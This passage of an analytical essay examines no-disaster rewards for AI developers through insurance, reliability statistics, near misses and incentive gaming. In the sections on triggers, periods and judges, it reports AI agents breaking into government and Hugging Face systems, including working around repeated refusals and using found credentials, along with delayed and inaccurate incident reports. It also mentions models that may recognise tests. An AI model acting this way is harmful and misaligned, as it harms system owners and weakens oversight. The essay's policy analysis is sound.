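The bonds were small: $25,000 for a company with up to ten wells, $50,000 for one with 11 to 99, and $250,000 for one with 100 or more. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from insurers turning the riskiest firms away or charging them more, and from those firms leaving. This fits the theory about entry, since a bonus for every year without a spill would have given the same firms a reason to stay.

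The small bonds later failed to cover the cost of cleanup. A company with 100 wells posts $2,500 a well, but plugging a well commonly costs tens of thousands of dollars. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas in one year of the pandemic, leaving many abandoned wells. It quotes a campaigner who expects taxpayers to pay for plugging them. But in a 2001 review of such requirements across the United States, Boyd concluded that they significantly improve deterrence and cost recovery despite their flaws.

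The Texas results are good evidence that bonds can change who operates in a hazardous industry. But spills and abandoned wells are common enough for an insurer to learn which companies cause them, so the results provide little evidence about whether an insurer could tell which companies are likely to cause a catastrophe that has never occurred.

### American nuclear power

Nuclear insurance in the United States is a closer match to the problem of rare catastrophe. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each nuclear power site carries about $500 million of private liability insurance. The insurers put a large part of each premium in a reserve, and after ten years they refund what they have not paid out in claims.

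The operators themselves fund this no-disaster reward, but it gives each of them very little reason to be careful, because the refund depends on losses across the whole industry and the sums are small. A site with one reactor pays roughly $1.3 million a year in premiums, so even a full refund of ten years' premiums would be $13 million. By the basic condition, that would justify spending only $1,300 a year on a precaution that lowers the yearly chance of an accident by 1 in 10,000. The refund is better understood as a way to return money that the insurers collected because they could not tell how large the losses would be.

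Operators pay no premium for the second layer of insurance. If an accident causes more damage than the first layer covers, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in yearly installments of no more than about $25 million. With some 95 reactors, this could raise about $15 billion. No accident has yet required these contributions. The first layer covered the roughly $71 million in claims and legal costs from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the country's most serious at a commercial plant.

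The threat of the assessment has cost operators almost nothing for decades and remains in force. It also avoids tying up $15 billion. To make operators' promise to pay believable, the federal regulator requires them to show that they could pay a yearly installment.

An operator owes the same assessment wherever the accident happens. A precaution at its own plant only reduces the chance that it will have to pay for an accident there. At $158 million per reactor, cutting the yearly risk by 1 in 10,000 saves the operator an average of $15,800 a year. The operator has much more to lose in the plant itself, which can be worth billions of dollars. But the shared bill gives each operator a reason to care about safety at every other plant. In 1979 the companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. They did so in response to Three Mile Island, so it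 is hard to say how much the shared bill contributed.

Operators owe nothing beyond the two layers. If a catastrophe cost more than that, Congress would have to decide whether and how to compensate the victims. The system can therefore pay for a large accident, but operators remain judgment proof against the largest ones.

### Paying firms not to do harm

A careful company may reasonably ask why the state should pay others to do what they ought to do anyway. Brookings' *Should we pay people not to commit crime?* discusses this objection to a program in Richmond, California, which pays the residents it identifies as most likely to commit violent crimes up to $1,000 a month to take part in activities such as group therapy. The article says that paying them seems like an insult to hard-working, law-abiding citizens, but that the program has had some success.

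One defense of Richmond's payments is that threats have already failed with these residents and a shooting costs far more than the payments. The first reason partly applies to AI companies, because limited liability makes threats against them too weak. But unlike most of these residents, the company's shareholders are not poor, and nobody has to develop a dangerous AI model. Paying a company for every year without a catastrophe also treats it as having been entitled to impose the risk.

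In *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci defend rewards in two kinds of case. The first is when the lawmaker does not know what it can reasonably expect of each person. For example, the law rewards composers instead of punishing everyone who fails to write good music, because most people cannot do it. The second is when the law demands much more of some people than of others, as when a few families must give up land for a highway. Regulators face the first problem with AI, since they do not know which safeguards a developer could invent. But a bond that depends only on the outcome does not require that knowledge either, and it leaves the cost with the developer. The second defense is weak for a company that chose the activity, though it is stronger if the state orders one developer to take precautions for everyone's benefit while its rivals do nothing.

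Payment may also invite threats. A developer that had always meant to keep its safeguard could threaten to drop it, claiming that it was too expensive, in the hope of being paid. Paying the developer this year does not stop it from making the same threat next year. Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, argues more broadly that firms respond to regulatory rewards by playing games with the regulator, and that punishment is more useful. Well-organized companies can also lobby for larger rewards, whereas few would lobby for a larger bond.

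The state can weaken such threats by fixing one schedule of payments in advance and refusing to negotiate with individual companies. It must then pay every careful company, including those that would have kept their safeguards anyway. If the state can withhold a license, a better option is to require the developer to deposit a bond before it starts. A developer that threatened to become careless would then be risking its own money. The bond is limited to what the developer and its investors can deposit, and if the state considers the activity indispensable, the developer may not believe that the state would ever withhold the license.

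## What the absence of a disaster proves, and how to establish it

Bonuses, bonds, premium refunds and fines all depend on whether a disaster has occurred. But a firm that has gone ten years without one may be careful or just lucky, and when disasters are rare, its record is only weak evidence of which.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a careful firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year and a careless firm has a 1 in 100 chance. Their chances of a year without a disaster are 0.999 and 0.99, so a clean year is about 1.009 times as likely if the firm is careful. This figure is called the likelihood ratio. An observer who initially thought the firm equally likely to be careful or careless should, after one clean year, put the chance that it is careful at 50.2 percent.

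If the years are independent, their ratios multiply. A hundred clean years give a ratio of about 2.5, which raises the chance that the firm is careful to 71 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes about 325 clean years. It takes more than 29,000 in the invented AI example, where dropping the safeguard raises the yearly chance of catastrophe from 2 to 3 in 10,000.

A disaster is better evidence than the absence of one, because it is ten times as likely at the careless firm as at the careful one. But it still proves little about any one firm, because if nine firms in ten are careful, nearly half of all disasters will happen at careful firms.

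Often the observer has no careless firm for comparison and wants to know how large the risk could be. If each trial carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the chance of no failures in n independent trials would be 0.999 to the power n, which falls to 5 percent after about 3,000 trials. So 3,000 trials without a failure let an observer be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because n clean trials support an upper limit of about 3/n. Reaching 99 percent confidence in the same limit takes about 4,600 trials. By the rule of three, showing that a yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean years.

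### The experience of software engineers

Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. If a system only just met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft using it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

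Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. The first failure would take over a million years to appear on average with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Finding and removing bugs during testing doesn't shorten it enough. For six experimental programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

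Littlewood and Strigini put the limit in a form that needs no choice of confidence level. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then watches it run for a time t₀ without failing, should give it a probability of

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

of running for a further time t. The program has an even chance of lasting as long again. By the same formula, ten clean years at an AI developer would give only a 10 percent chance of another ninety.

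An observer can end up much more confident than that only by starting out confident. In one version of their model, someone who initially gives a program an even chance of lasting 10,000 years would give it an even chance of lasting another 10,010 after ten years without a disaster. Nearly all of the final confidence comes from the initial belief, so that belief needs its own justification.

A good record with earlier products is some, but limited, evidence that the next one will meet the required standard. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a development method and learns that all n products built with it met the standard, the expected chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11 in 12. AI developers have a further difficulty because they replace their models often, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a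 fault worse than the one it removes.

When more people use the same AI model, the opportunities for disaster grow along with the evidence, so heavy use does little to show that disasters will be rare in a given year. After one year without a disaster, an observer can be 95 percent confident only that disasters happen fewer than three times a year on average, whether people held a million conversations with the model that year or a trillion.

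Testing can establish higher reliability if the tests run much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that about 16 months of testing could show that a system receiving one input a day meets the aviation standard, if each test took a tenth of a second. They add that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that this will always be practical.

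In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheaper computers have made very extensive simulation feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that checks the results can be trusted. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently in use, a concern that came up in connection with the AISI exercises.

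### Why weak evidence can still deter

A reward can still work, because the basic condition depends on what the firm expects before the year begins, not on whether anyone can later tell that the firm was careful.

Suppose care costs $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A reward of about $111 million for each year without a disaster is enough to make a firm that understands the odds take care. The principal will pay it almost every year and learn almost nothing about whether the firm did so.

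Weak evidence makes the reward expensive, as it did with a stress that barely separated careful developers from careless ones. Let L be the likelihood ratio, the probability that a careful firm produces the rewarded result divided by the probability that a careless one does. If the firm has nothing else to lose, the smallest reward that induces care costs the principal, on average, L/(L − 1) times the cost of care. That is about 111 times the cost of care when L is 1.009, but only twice when L is 2.

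Payments can be based on a clean record, even though it is weak evidence that a developer or deployer can be trusted. A regulator who relaxed inspections after ten clean years would be relying on a likelihood ratio of about 1.09.

### Courts, measurable events and industry losses

The contract also needs a trigger, the written test that decides whether the disaster has occurred. The closest discussion for AI concerns catastrophe bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that developers pay investors a yearly fee, and that the investors lose some or all of their money if an AI catastrophe occurs. Investors would want a high fee because there is no long record of losses, and the article assumes 10 to 14 percent against an expected loss of 2 percent a year.

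It considers three triggers. The first is a court award of damages, which is likely to be accurate but slow. The second is a measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. That allows quick payment, but somebody has to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe. The third is an index of losses from AI across the whole industry, which avoids arguments over which company was to blame.

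| Trigger | Speed | Accuracy | Effect on a developer that would lose a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court award | Probably years | High if the court can establish the cause | Weaker if nobody sues, or if the loss comes much later |
| Measurable event | Fast once somebody detects the event | Depends on how closely the event goes with real harm | Strong for that event, weak for any harm that bypasses it |
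| Industry-wide losses | Depends on how fast losses can be counted | No need to blame one firm, but someone must decide which losses AI caused | Depends on rivals' care as well as its own |

A developer with a catastrophe bond receives money when the trigger is met, so it wants a quick decision, whereas one with a no-disaster reward loses money and so gains from a long court case. AI Frontiers suggests combining two triggers, so that a technical failure would move the money into escrow and a court would then decide who gets it. For a reward, that would mean freezing the payment as soon as a specified event came to light. The developer would then have little to gain from delay, although an innocent one would have to wait for its money.

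The article also warns that an industry index could weaken incentives by sharing the cost of a failure. Whether a reward does this depends on how the principal sets it up. Suppose each of five developers loses its own $1 trillion reward if any of them causes a catastrophe. A developer that adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe still loses an expected $100 million, almost exactly what it would lose if the contract counted only its own disasters. It also has a reason to warn its rivals about dangers. But if the five share a single $1 trillion reward equally, each has $200 billion to lose, and the same added risk costs it an expected $20 million.

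This works less well when the index counts common events. If a developer's rivals alone have a 50% chance of setting off the trigger in a given year, the developer will lose the reward half the time whatever it does, which halves its incentive.

One reader of AI Frontiers asked what it means for an AI to control resources held in a fund under the name of a person who always follows the AI's instructions. The reader also asked who would be responsible if AIs from several laboratories worked together, or if a person used AI to obtain a biological weapon and then released it. Shared blame is somewhat easier to handle with a reward than in a lawsuit, because a court has to divide the damages, whereas a contract can take the whole reward from every developer whose model was a necessary cause.

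Another reader objected that the catastrophes people fear most would leave no courts or industry. This is a serious objection to insurance, which is supposed to pay someone afterward. It matters less for a reward, because a developer that destroyed everything could not collect it.

Even minor events can be difficult to classify. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays OpenAI's account of what its models did to Australian government websites during internal training and evaluation in June 2026. At a portal for statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance program, a model gained access, ran commands and retrieved internal files. At Victoria's health department, agents used an exposed access key they had found, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information should have been accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and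 Welfare, agents tried and failed to get around access controls and downloaded material that appears to have been public.

A trigger worded as "unauthorised access to a government system" would cover the Medicare portal. Lawyers could argue at length about whether it covers the Victoria case, and it would cover the third case only if a failed attempt counts.

### Choosing the period

A contract that rewards a year without incidents has to specify which year an incident belongs to and how long afterward the principal may refuse to pay. Two incidents at OpenAI show how much can depend on those choices.

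| | Medicare statistics portal | Hugging Face, a platform for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | June 19, Australian time | July 11 |
| The victim knew of a break-in | September 11 | July 16 at the latest |
| OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible | August 12 at the latest | July 20 |
| The public learned that OpenAI was responsible | September 24 | July 21 |
| Days from break-in to public attribution | 97 | 10 |

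The Medicare dates come mostly from government emails and text messages that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged into a timeline. OpenAI recorded the incident during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it had begun because of the attack on Hugging Face. It waited until September 10 to email a public inbox for security tips, where staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's own systems had failed to detect the break-in. The government therefore learned of it only because the Hugging Face attack had led OpenAI to search its old records.

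Hugging Face detected the intruders itself but did not know whose they were. According to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16, after Hugging Face had announced the attack, to ask whether it was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help revoking Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the attack to July 11.

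Other companies have had similar delays. Anadolu Agency reported that on July 30 Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations during misconfigured tests that dated back to April, at least three months earlier. Jose and Thomas add that Google and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their agents gained access to outside systems.

Suppose Australia had promised OpenAI a reward for every quarter without a break-in, payable the day after the quarter ended. Australia would have paid on July 1 for the quarter that included the Medicare incident. Nobody at OpenAI would have had to lie to collect the reward, because the company had not yet begun its review. If the payment had been due three months later, the incident would have become public just a week before the due date.

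The contract should count an incident in the period when it happened, and let the principal withhold or reclaim the reward if the incident is discovered within some longer period. A flaw in a model may cause harm years after release. Counting that harm against the year of release gives the developer a reason to make the model safe before releasing it, but that year's reward then stays uncertain for as long as the model is in use.

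People would notice a $10 trillion catastrophe without searching old records. Delays in discovery matter for the smaller, more frequent events that a principal might choose as triggers to make the reward affordable.

### Choosing the judge

In each of the OpenAI cases, the company held most of the evidence about its own agents. After the Hugging Face attack, it commissioned a review from two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published 91 pages. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. That limit may have been sensible for studying a single attack, but a judge deciding whether OpenAI had gone the whole summer without a break-in would also have needed evidence from June.

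A judge with only public information would have struggled to tell which period the attack fell in. On July 24, eight days after the first announcement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that neither company had given the exact date of the attack.

First reports can also be wrong or incomplete. On September 10, OpenAI told the Australian agency by email that it had found no evidence that the model had obtained credentials. On September 28, OpenAI published a statement that listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A contract settled on the basis of the first report would have relied on wrong information.

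Outsiders can find some evidence without the developer's help. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026) describes how Transluce found three more episodes, from May and June, in which AI agents had probed websites for weaknesses. Transluce saw no sign that any of the probes had succeeded, and it could tie only two of the episodes directly to a group of agents attributed to OpenAI. To go further, a judge would need the developer's internal logs, the freedom to choose which months to examine, and pay that didn't depend on the verdict. Even then, a developer would still have many ways to hide an incident.

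### Near misses as a substitute

A principal that cannot wait for catastrophes might count near misses. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. The Medicare incident is arguably a near miss. The portal held only aggregate statistics, but the agent got in by working around repeated refusals, and it might have done the same at a site that held patients' records.

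The absence of near misses is much better evidence of care than the absence of disasters if careless firms have near misses much more often than careful ones. Suppose a careful firm has a near miss in one year out of ten, and a careless firm in four years out of ten. The careful firm is then 1.5 times as likely (0.9 ÷ 0.6) to have a year without one. Rewarding such years would cost the principal three times the cost of care, instead of the 111 times in the earlier example. Ten such years in a row would give a likelihood ratio of about 58, far more than a hundred years without a disaster would.

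But a firm usually has to find its own near misses, and a careful firm is likely to look harder. If the careful firm finds all of them and the careless one finds a quarter, both will report a near miss in one year out of ten. The principal could not tell them apart, and a reward for years without a reported near miss would give neither firm a reason to take care. If the careless firm found fewer than a quarter, the reward would favour it. A near miss is therefore a useful trigger mainly when someone outside the firm can detect it, as Hugging Face did.

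Near misses must also have the same causes as the catastrophe. A bridge that carries twice its normal load will almost certainly carry the normal one, so engineers can learn about ordinary use from extreme tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of events that are not obvious, so withstanding one severe attack may reveal nothing about a milder one of a different kind.

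A falling number of near misses may not mean that a catastrophe is becoming less likely. Engineers tend to remove the faults that cause trouble most often first, because those show themselves first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running. A developer could fix every fault behind its near misses and report fewer each year, yet leave the rarest faults in place, including any that could cause a catastrophe.

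### How a near miss can make people bolder

People often draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but quite differently after a failure.

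In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

How people interpret a near miss affects the risks they take afterwards. Tinsley and colleagues found this in decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and encouraged precautions. The reassuring interpretation seems to be more common. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for safety professionals, says the research shows unequivocally that near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them.

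This is consistent with stress-conditional rewards, which pay firms for surviving stress that careless firms tend not to survive. But chance decides the outcome of a near miss, so a careless firm might have come through just as well.

A reward that depends only on whether a disaster occurs could reinforce the mistake that Dillon and Tinsley found, because the firm receives the same full payment after a near miss as after a quiet year. Executives could reasonably take the payment as confirmation that they managed the risk well. Leaders can counteract this effect. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports a study that found people at NASA recognised more near misses when their leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. A contract might encourage attention to near misses by requiring the firm to explain each one before it receives the reward, or by charging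 it damages for the harm that nearly happened.

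## How the reward can be earned without being safe

Executives who mistake luck for care after a near miss are sincere, but a firm can also deliberately appear careful while taking the risk that the reward was supposed to prevent. The most exact analysis of this problem comes from finance, because investors pay fund managers for results that a gambler can match by luck.

### Copying a skilled fund manager

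A hedge fund is a lightly regulated investment fund that often keeps its trades secret, even from investors. The manager typically takes a yearly fee of 1 to 2 percent of the fund, plus 20 percent of whatever it earns above a benchmark. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how a manager with no skill can collect these fees by copying a skilled manager's results, without knowing how that manager achieved them.

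Suppose safe bonds pay 5 percent a year, and the skilled manager adds another 10 percent on top. The unskilled manager starts with $100 million. Once a year he sells 110 million options, each of which pays the buyer $1 if share prices fall below a certain level by a certain day. The chance of that is 1 in 11, so the options sell for about 9 cents each and bring in $10 million. If prices hold up, his $110 million in bonds grows to $115.5 million by the end of the year, the same amount the skilled manager would have. If prices fall, he owes the buyers $110 million and the fund is empty.

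On average he has added nothing, since a 10-in-11 chance of having $110 million is worth $100 million. But in most years he looks skilled, and he earns a first-year fee of about $4.4 million. His fund has a 38.6 percent chance of lasting ten years. Foster and Young estimate his expected fees over those ten years at more than $40 million, compared with more than $80 million for the skilled manager. They add that new investors will be as keen to join his fund as the skilled manager's, because the two records are identical until his fund collapses.

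Watching for longer doesn't help much. Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, consider an investor who thinks a manager is equally likely to be talented or lucky. If the manager beats the market by 8 percent every year, the investor needs about 38 years of results to be 95 percent sure that the manager is talented.

### Why changing the pay rules does not help

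A later paper, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), proves that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones by their returns alone. The earlier paper shows how the usual remedies fail.

One remedy, paying a bonus only when the fund rises above its previous peak, does not reduce the unskilled manager's bonuses, because his fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses.

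Another is to delay the bonus until the fund closes after ten years. If the fund survives, it will have grown to about $352 million, and the manager collects $43.3 million. Foster and Young call the $43.3 million his expected bonus, but their formula gives what he receives if the fund survives. Allowing for the chance of collapse, he can expect about $16.7 million, plus about $24 million in yearly management fees, even though he adds no value. The delay doesn't deter him because his fake profits build up as fast as his risk of ruin.

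Noe and Young find the same for the delays of three to five years that banks typically use. In their example, a trader with $500 million sells insurance against an event that has a 1 in 20 chance of happening each year, and he keeps a fifth of his apparent profit. If he is paid yearly, he receives $5 million after each year without the event. If he is paid once after five years, he has a 77 percent chance of receiving about $28 million. His expected pay over the five years is about $21 million either way.

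Some banks have proposed paying bonuses in bonds that turn into shares if the bank gets into trouble. Noe and Young argue that such bonuses can even reward risk-taking. Investors demand more interest on these bonds when trouble is more likely, and the extra interest makes up for the banker's extra chance of loss. A state would make a similar mistake if it paid a careless developer a larger reward to compensate for the greater chance of losing it.

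Requiring the manager to invest his own money in the fund doesn't work either. He sells the options at a fair price, so on average the gamble doesn't reduce the value of his stake.

A penalty large enough to keep out unskilled managers generally keeps out skilled ones too. Suppose each manager has to deposit $10 million and loses it if the fund collapses within ten years. Counting only returns above the safe rate, a skilled manager could have turned that $10 million into $25.9 million by investing it himself, so he will run the fund only if his fees exceed $15.9 million. An unskilled manager has a 38.6 percent chance of collecting the fees and otherwise loses the deposit, so he too comes out ahead only if the fees exceed $15.9 million. Noe and Young allow one exception, a severe personal penalty for bad results that goes beyond what limited liability permits.

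### What carries over to safety

A no-disaster reward has the same weakness as the manager's fee, because reckless and careful firms both collect it in most years. The developer in the invented AI example can also appear safe for much longer than the fund manager can appear skilled. The developer saves its $200 million by accepting an extra risk of only 1 in 10,000. A manager who sold protection against an event that unlikely would raise his return by about 0.01 percent, too little to impress investors. To fake a 10 percent gain, he has to accept a 1-in-11 chance of ruin every year.

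However, Foster and Young's result is about distinguishing skilled managers from unskilled ones, whereas a no-disaster reward is meant to change how developers behave. A contract can't make an unskilled manager skilled, but a careless developer can become careful by spending $200 million, and a $2 trillion stake gives it reason to. The impossibility result therefore doesn't contradict the basic condition.

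The finding about deposits doesn't carry over to AI developers either. It depends on the skilled manager giving up unusually high returns by tying up the money, a loss that exactly offsets the unskilled manager's greater risk of losing the deposit. Running a safeguard doesn't make a developer a better investor, so careful and careless developers give up the same ordinary return on a deposit, and the careless one is more likely to lose it.

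Telling firms apart still matters when they differ in ways the state can't see. If the same safeguard cost a second developer $400 million a year, a $2 trillion stake would not make it worth keeping. The state would still pay that developer $1 trillion in almost every year and get nothing in return.

Noe and Young show how the same problem affects hiring. A scientist who works hard, at a personal cost of £10,000, has a 1 percent chance of making an invention, and a lazy one has none. A prize of £1 million for the invention motivates the scientist to work hard and costs the firm only £10,000 on average. A bank's risk manager, at the same personal cost, can prevent a 1 percent chance of collapse. He also needs £1 million, but the bank has to pay it in every year without a collapse. A manager with a typical dislike of risk would accept about £330,000. But the job is most attractive to people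 who don't mind risk and plan to neglect the work, so applicants have reason to hide how much risk they tolerate.

The imitator may be sincere. Foster and Young say it hardly matters to investors whether a manager is deceiving them or himself. But a self-deceived developer may be harder to influence with a safety reward. If it is convinced that its safeguard does nothing, it expects to collect the reward with or without the safeguard, so a reward of any size gives it no reason to keep the safeguard.

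### Openness and flexible pay dates

Foster and Young argue that delayed bonuses and clawbacks can't stop the gaming unless managers also reveal their positions and strategies. An investor who saw that the manager had sold options capable of wiping out the fund wouldn't need to study his record. Noe and Young are less hopeful about disclosure, because a trader can take similar risks in foreign currencies or government debt, where they look like normal business, and he may believe in the trades himself.

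If a state could see that a developer was running a safeguard, it could subsidize the safeguard directly, so openness tends to make a no-disaster reward unnecessary rather than fixing it. Partial openness may be more useful, because an auditor who can't judge how much a safeguard lowers the risk may still be able to see that the developer has switched it off.

*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) changes the pay dates in a model where a fund manager can secretly choose any gamble. In a simplified version of the model, her best choice is to sell insurance against disaster and add random noise to the premiums so that investors can't recognise the trade. She is most tempted to gamble when she is impatient, when her apparent skill would work on a much larger fund, and when a few good results would greatly improve her reputation.

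The proposed contract moves her pay dates according to her cumulative results. It also adjusts the promised sum so that it never falls below what she could earn elsewhere, which leaves her no reason to renegotiate. The contract removes her incentive to gamble because a gamble can improve her reputation only until her true skill shows.

This differs from Foster and Young mainly in relying on a longer wait. Of the funds that fake 10 percent a year, fewer than 1 in 100 would still exist after fifty years. But a developer that dropped its safeguard would have a 99.5 percent chance of going fifty years without a catastrophe from that cause. The flexible contract might suit a bank's trading desk, but no practical pay date is late enough for risks as rare as the developer's.

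### Hiding and renaming incidents

Smaller, more common events could also trigger the loss of the reward, but they are easier to hide than a catastrophe. Suppose the state pays a developer $200 million for each year without a serious control failure, and the developer discovers a failure that outsiders have only a 1-in-5 chance of finding. The developer loses $200 million if it reports the failure, but only $40 million on average if it stays silent. To make reporting the better choice, the state would need a penalty for concealment of more than $800 million on top of the lost reward.

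Alternatively, the state could let a developer that promptly reports a failure keep $160 million. The developer would then gain nothing by hiding the failure, but having the failure would cost it only $40 million, a fifth of the intended amount. To restore the full incentive, the state would have to raise the reward to $1 billion, and it would have to pay even more if failures were harder to detect.

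Changing an incident's classification can work as well as hiding it. American employers generally have to record a workplace injury that needs medical treatment, but not one that needs only first aid. In a survey for the US Government Accountability Office's *Enhancing OSHA's Records Audit Process* (2009), more than a third of health practitioners who treat injured workers said employers or workers had pressured them to give inadequate treatment so that the employer wouldn't have to record the injury. Bonuses were only one possible motive. Workers also feared losing their jobs, and employers feared higher insurance costs and losing contracts.

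In *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), GAO found little research on the bonuses themselves. Of the six studies it identified, two examined whether safety rewards affected injury reporting, and neither found a link. Experts and industry officials nevertheless told GAO that rewards for low injury rates might discourage workers from reporting injuries. The survey is good evidence that people suppress records that will count against them, but the evidence that bonuses in particular cause this is weaker than the common warnings suggest.

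A reward shared by a whole team could add to the pressure not to report problems, since one engineer's report would cost every colleague money. Companies can instead reward workers for actions such as pointing out hazards. That avoids penalizing honesty, but it again pays for an input rather than an outcome, and staff may report trivial hazards to collect the money.

### Moving the risk later or elsewhere

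As the Medicare breach showed, a developer can collect a reward for a period in which an incident occurred if nobody has discovered it yet. It can also deliberately shift the danger outside the period. For example, near the end of a reward year, it might postpone an urgent repair that could set off the trigger, and leave the flaw for the following year.

Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, note that salespeople hurry or delay sales to earn more from their quotas, and that chief executives about to miss an earnings target can cut maintenance. They show that shifting results between periods in this way is mathematically the same problem as taking extra risk.

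A promise of future money also does little to deter someone who can take everything now. Noe and Young illustrate this with a borrower whose goose lays golden eggs. A lender can threaten to kill the goose if the borrower keeps the eggs. But if the borrower can make it lay all its eggs at once, he will take them and leave the lender a worthless goose. Similarly, a developer whose reward was ten years away might rush out every product it had, pay the profits to its shareholders and accept that it would probably lose the reward.

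A developer can also earn the reward by moving risk to another company. If the contract counts only disasters at the developer's own data centers, the developer can license its model to a start-up that has little to lose and leave the safeguards to the start-up.

A developer could also divide its work among ten subsidiaries, each eligible for its own $100 billion reward. A catastrophe at one of them would cost the group $100 billion in rewards instead of $1 trillion, although the state would still pay the full $1 trillion in most years. Foster and Young point out that a fund manager who fears ruin can do something similar by opening several funds, apparently under separate management, and gambling on different events in each. His total fees will then be close to the average.

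The contract should therefore count harm from any model the developer trained, whoever runs it, and cancel the whole group's rewards. This would be hard on a developer whose customer ignored its instructions, but it would give the developer a reason to choose customers carefully.

### After the reward is gone

A reward no longer discourages an agent from taking risks once the agent has lost it. A manager whose promised pay has fallen far enough starts to gamble for the same reason, but a yearly reward can create this problem suddenly, even in a healthy firm.

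Suppose the contract cancels the developer's $1 trillion reward after any serious incident, and one occurs at the end of February. For the remaining ten months of the year, the developer has only its own $1 trillion to lose. Dropping the safeguard for that time saves it about $167 million and adds about $83 million to its expected loss, so it drops the safeguard. If the state instead cancelled only part of the reward after a first incident, the remaining part would still have to be $1 trillion for the developer to keep the safeguard, so the whole reward would have to be larger from the start.

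Fund managers face a related temptation. According to an article in strategy+business, a manager who earns a bonus only by finishing in the top half of the rankings gets no bonus whether he finishes just below the middle or last. If he is behind near the end of the year, he has little to lose by taking more risk. Makarov and Plantin predict that "fallen stars", managers who showed great promise and then disappointed, are especially likely to gamble.

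The temptation to take more risk seems to be greatest when the bonus is still within reach. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan (2019), in *Do Portfolio Manager Contracts Contract Portfolio Management?*, predicted that mutual fund managers with one-sided bonuses would take more risk in the second half of the year if they were close to their benchmark at midyear. Their data supported this prediction, since among managers with performance contracts, those further from the benchmark increased their risk less. An AI developer that has lost its reward can't win it back by gambling, so it is tempted instead to stop paying for safety.

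### One bonus for every size of disaster

An all-or-nothing reward also treats a bad disaster the same as a far worse one. Take a deployer with $1 billion of its own that loses its reward if its AI system causes more than $1 billion of harm in a year. It can run the system in a way that has a 2 percent yearly chance of an accident doing $2 billion of harm, or in a way that has a 1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe doing $1 trillion of harm. The second option causes 250 times as much expected harm, but the deployer would lose its own money and the reward in either disaster, so it prefers the second, which is half as likely to go wrong.

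The reward can also encourage a deployer to gamble during an incident. Suppose an incident is heading for $1.2 billion of harm. The deployer could call in the authorities and accept that result, or it could try to fix the problem quietly, with a 90 percent chance of limiting the harm to $0.9 billion and a 10 percent chance of letting it grow to $3.9 billion. The average harm is $1.2 billion either way, but the quiet attempt saves the reward nine times out of ten. The deployer would still choose the quiet attempt if the worse result were $1 trillion.

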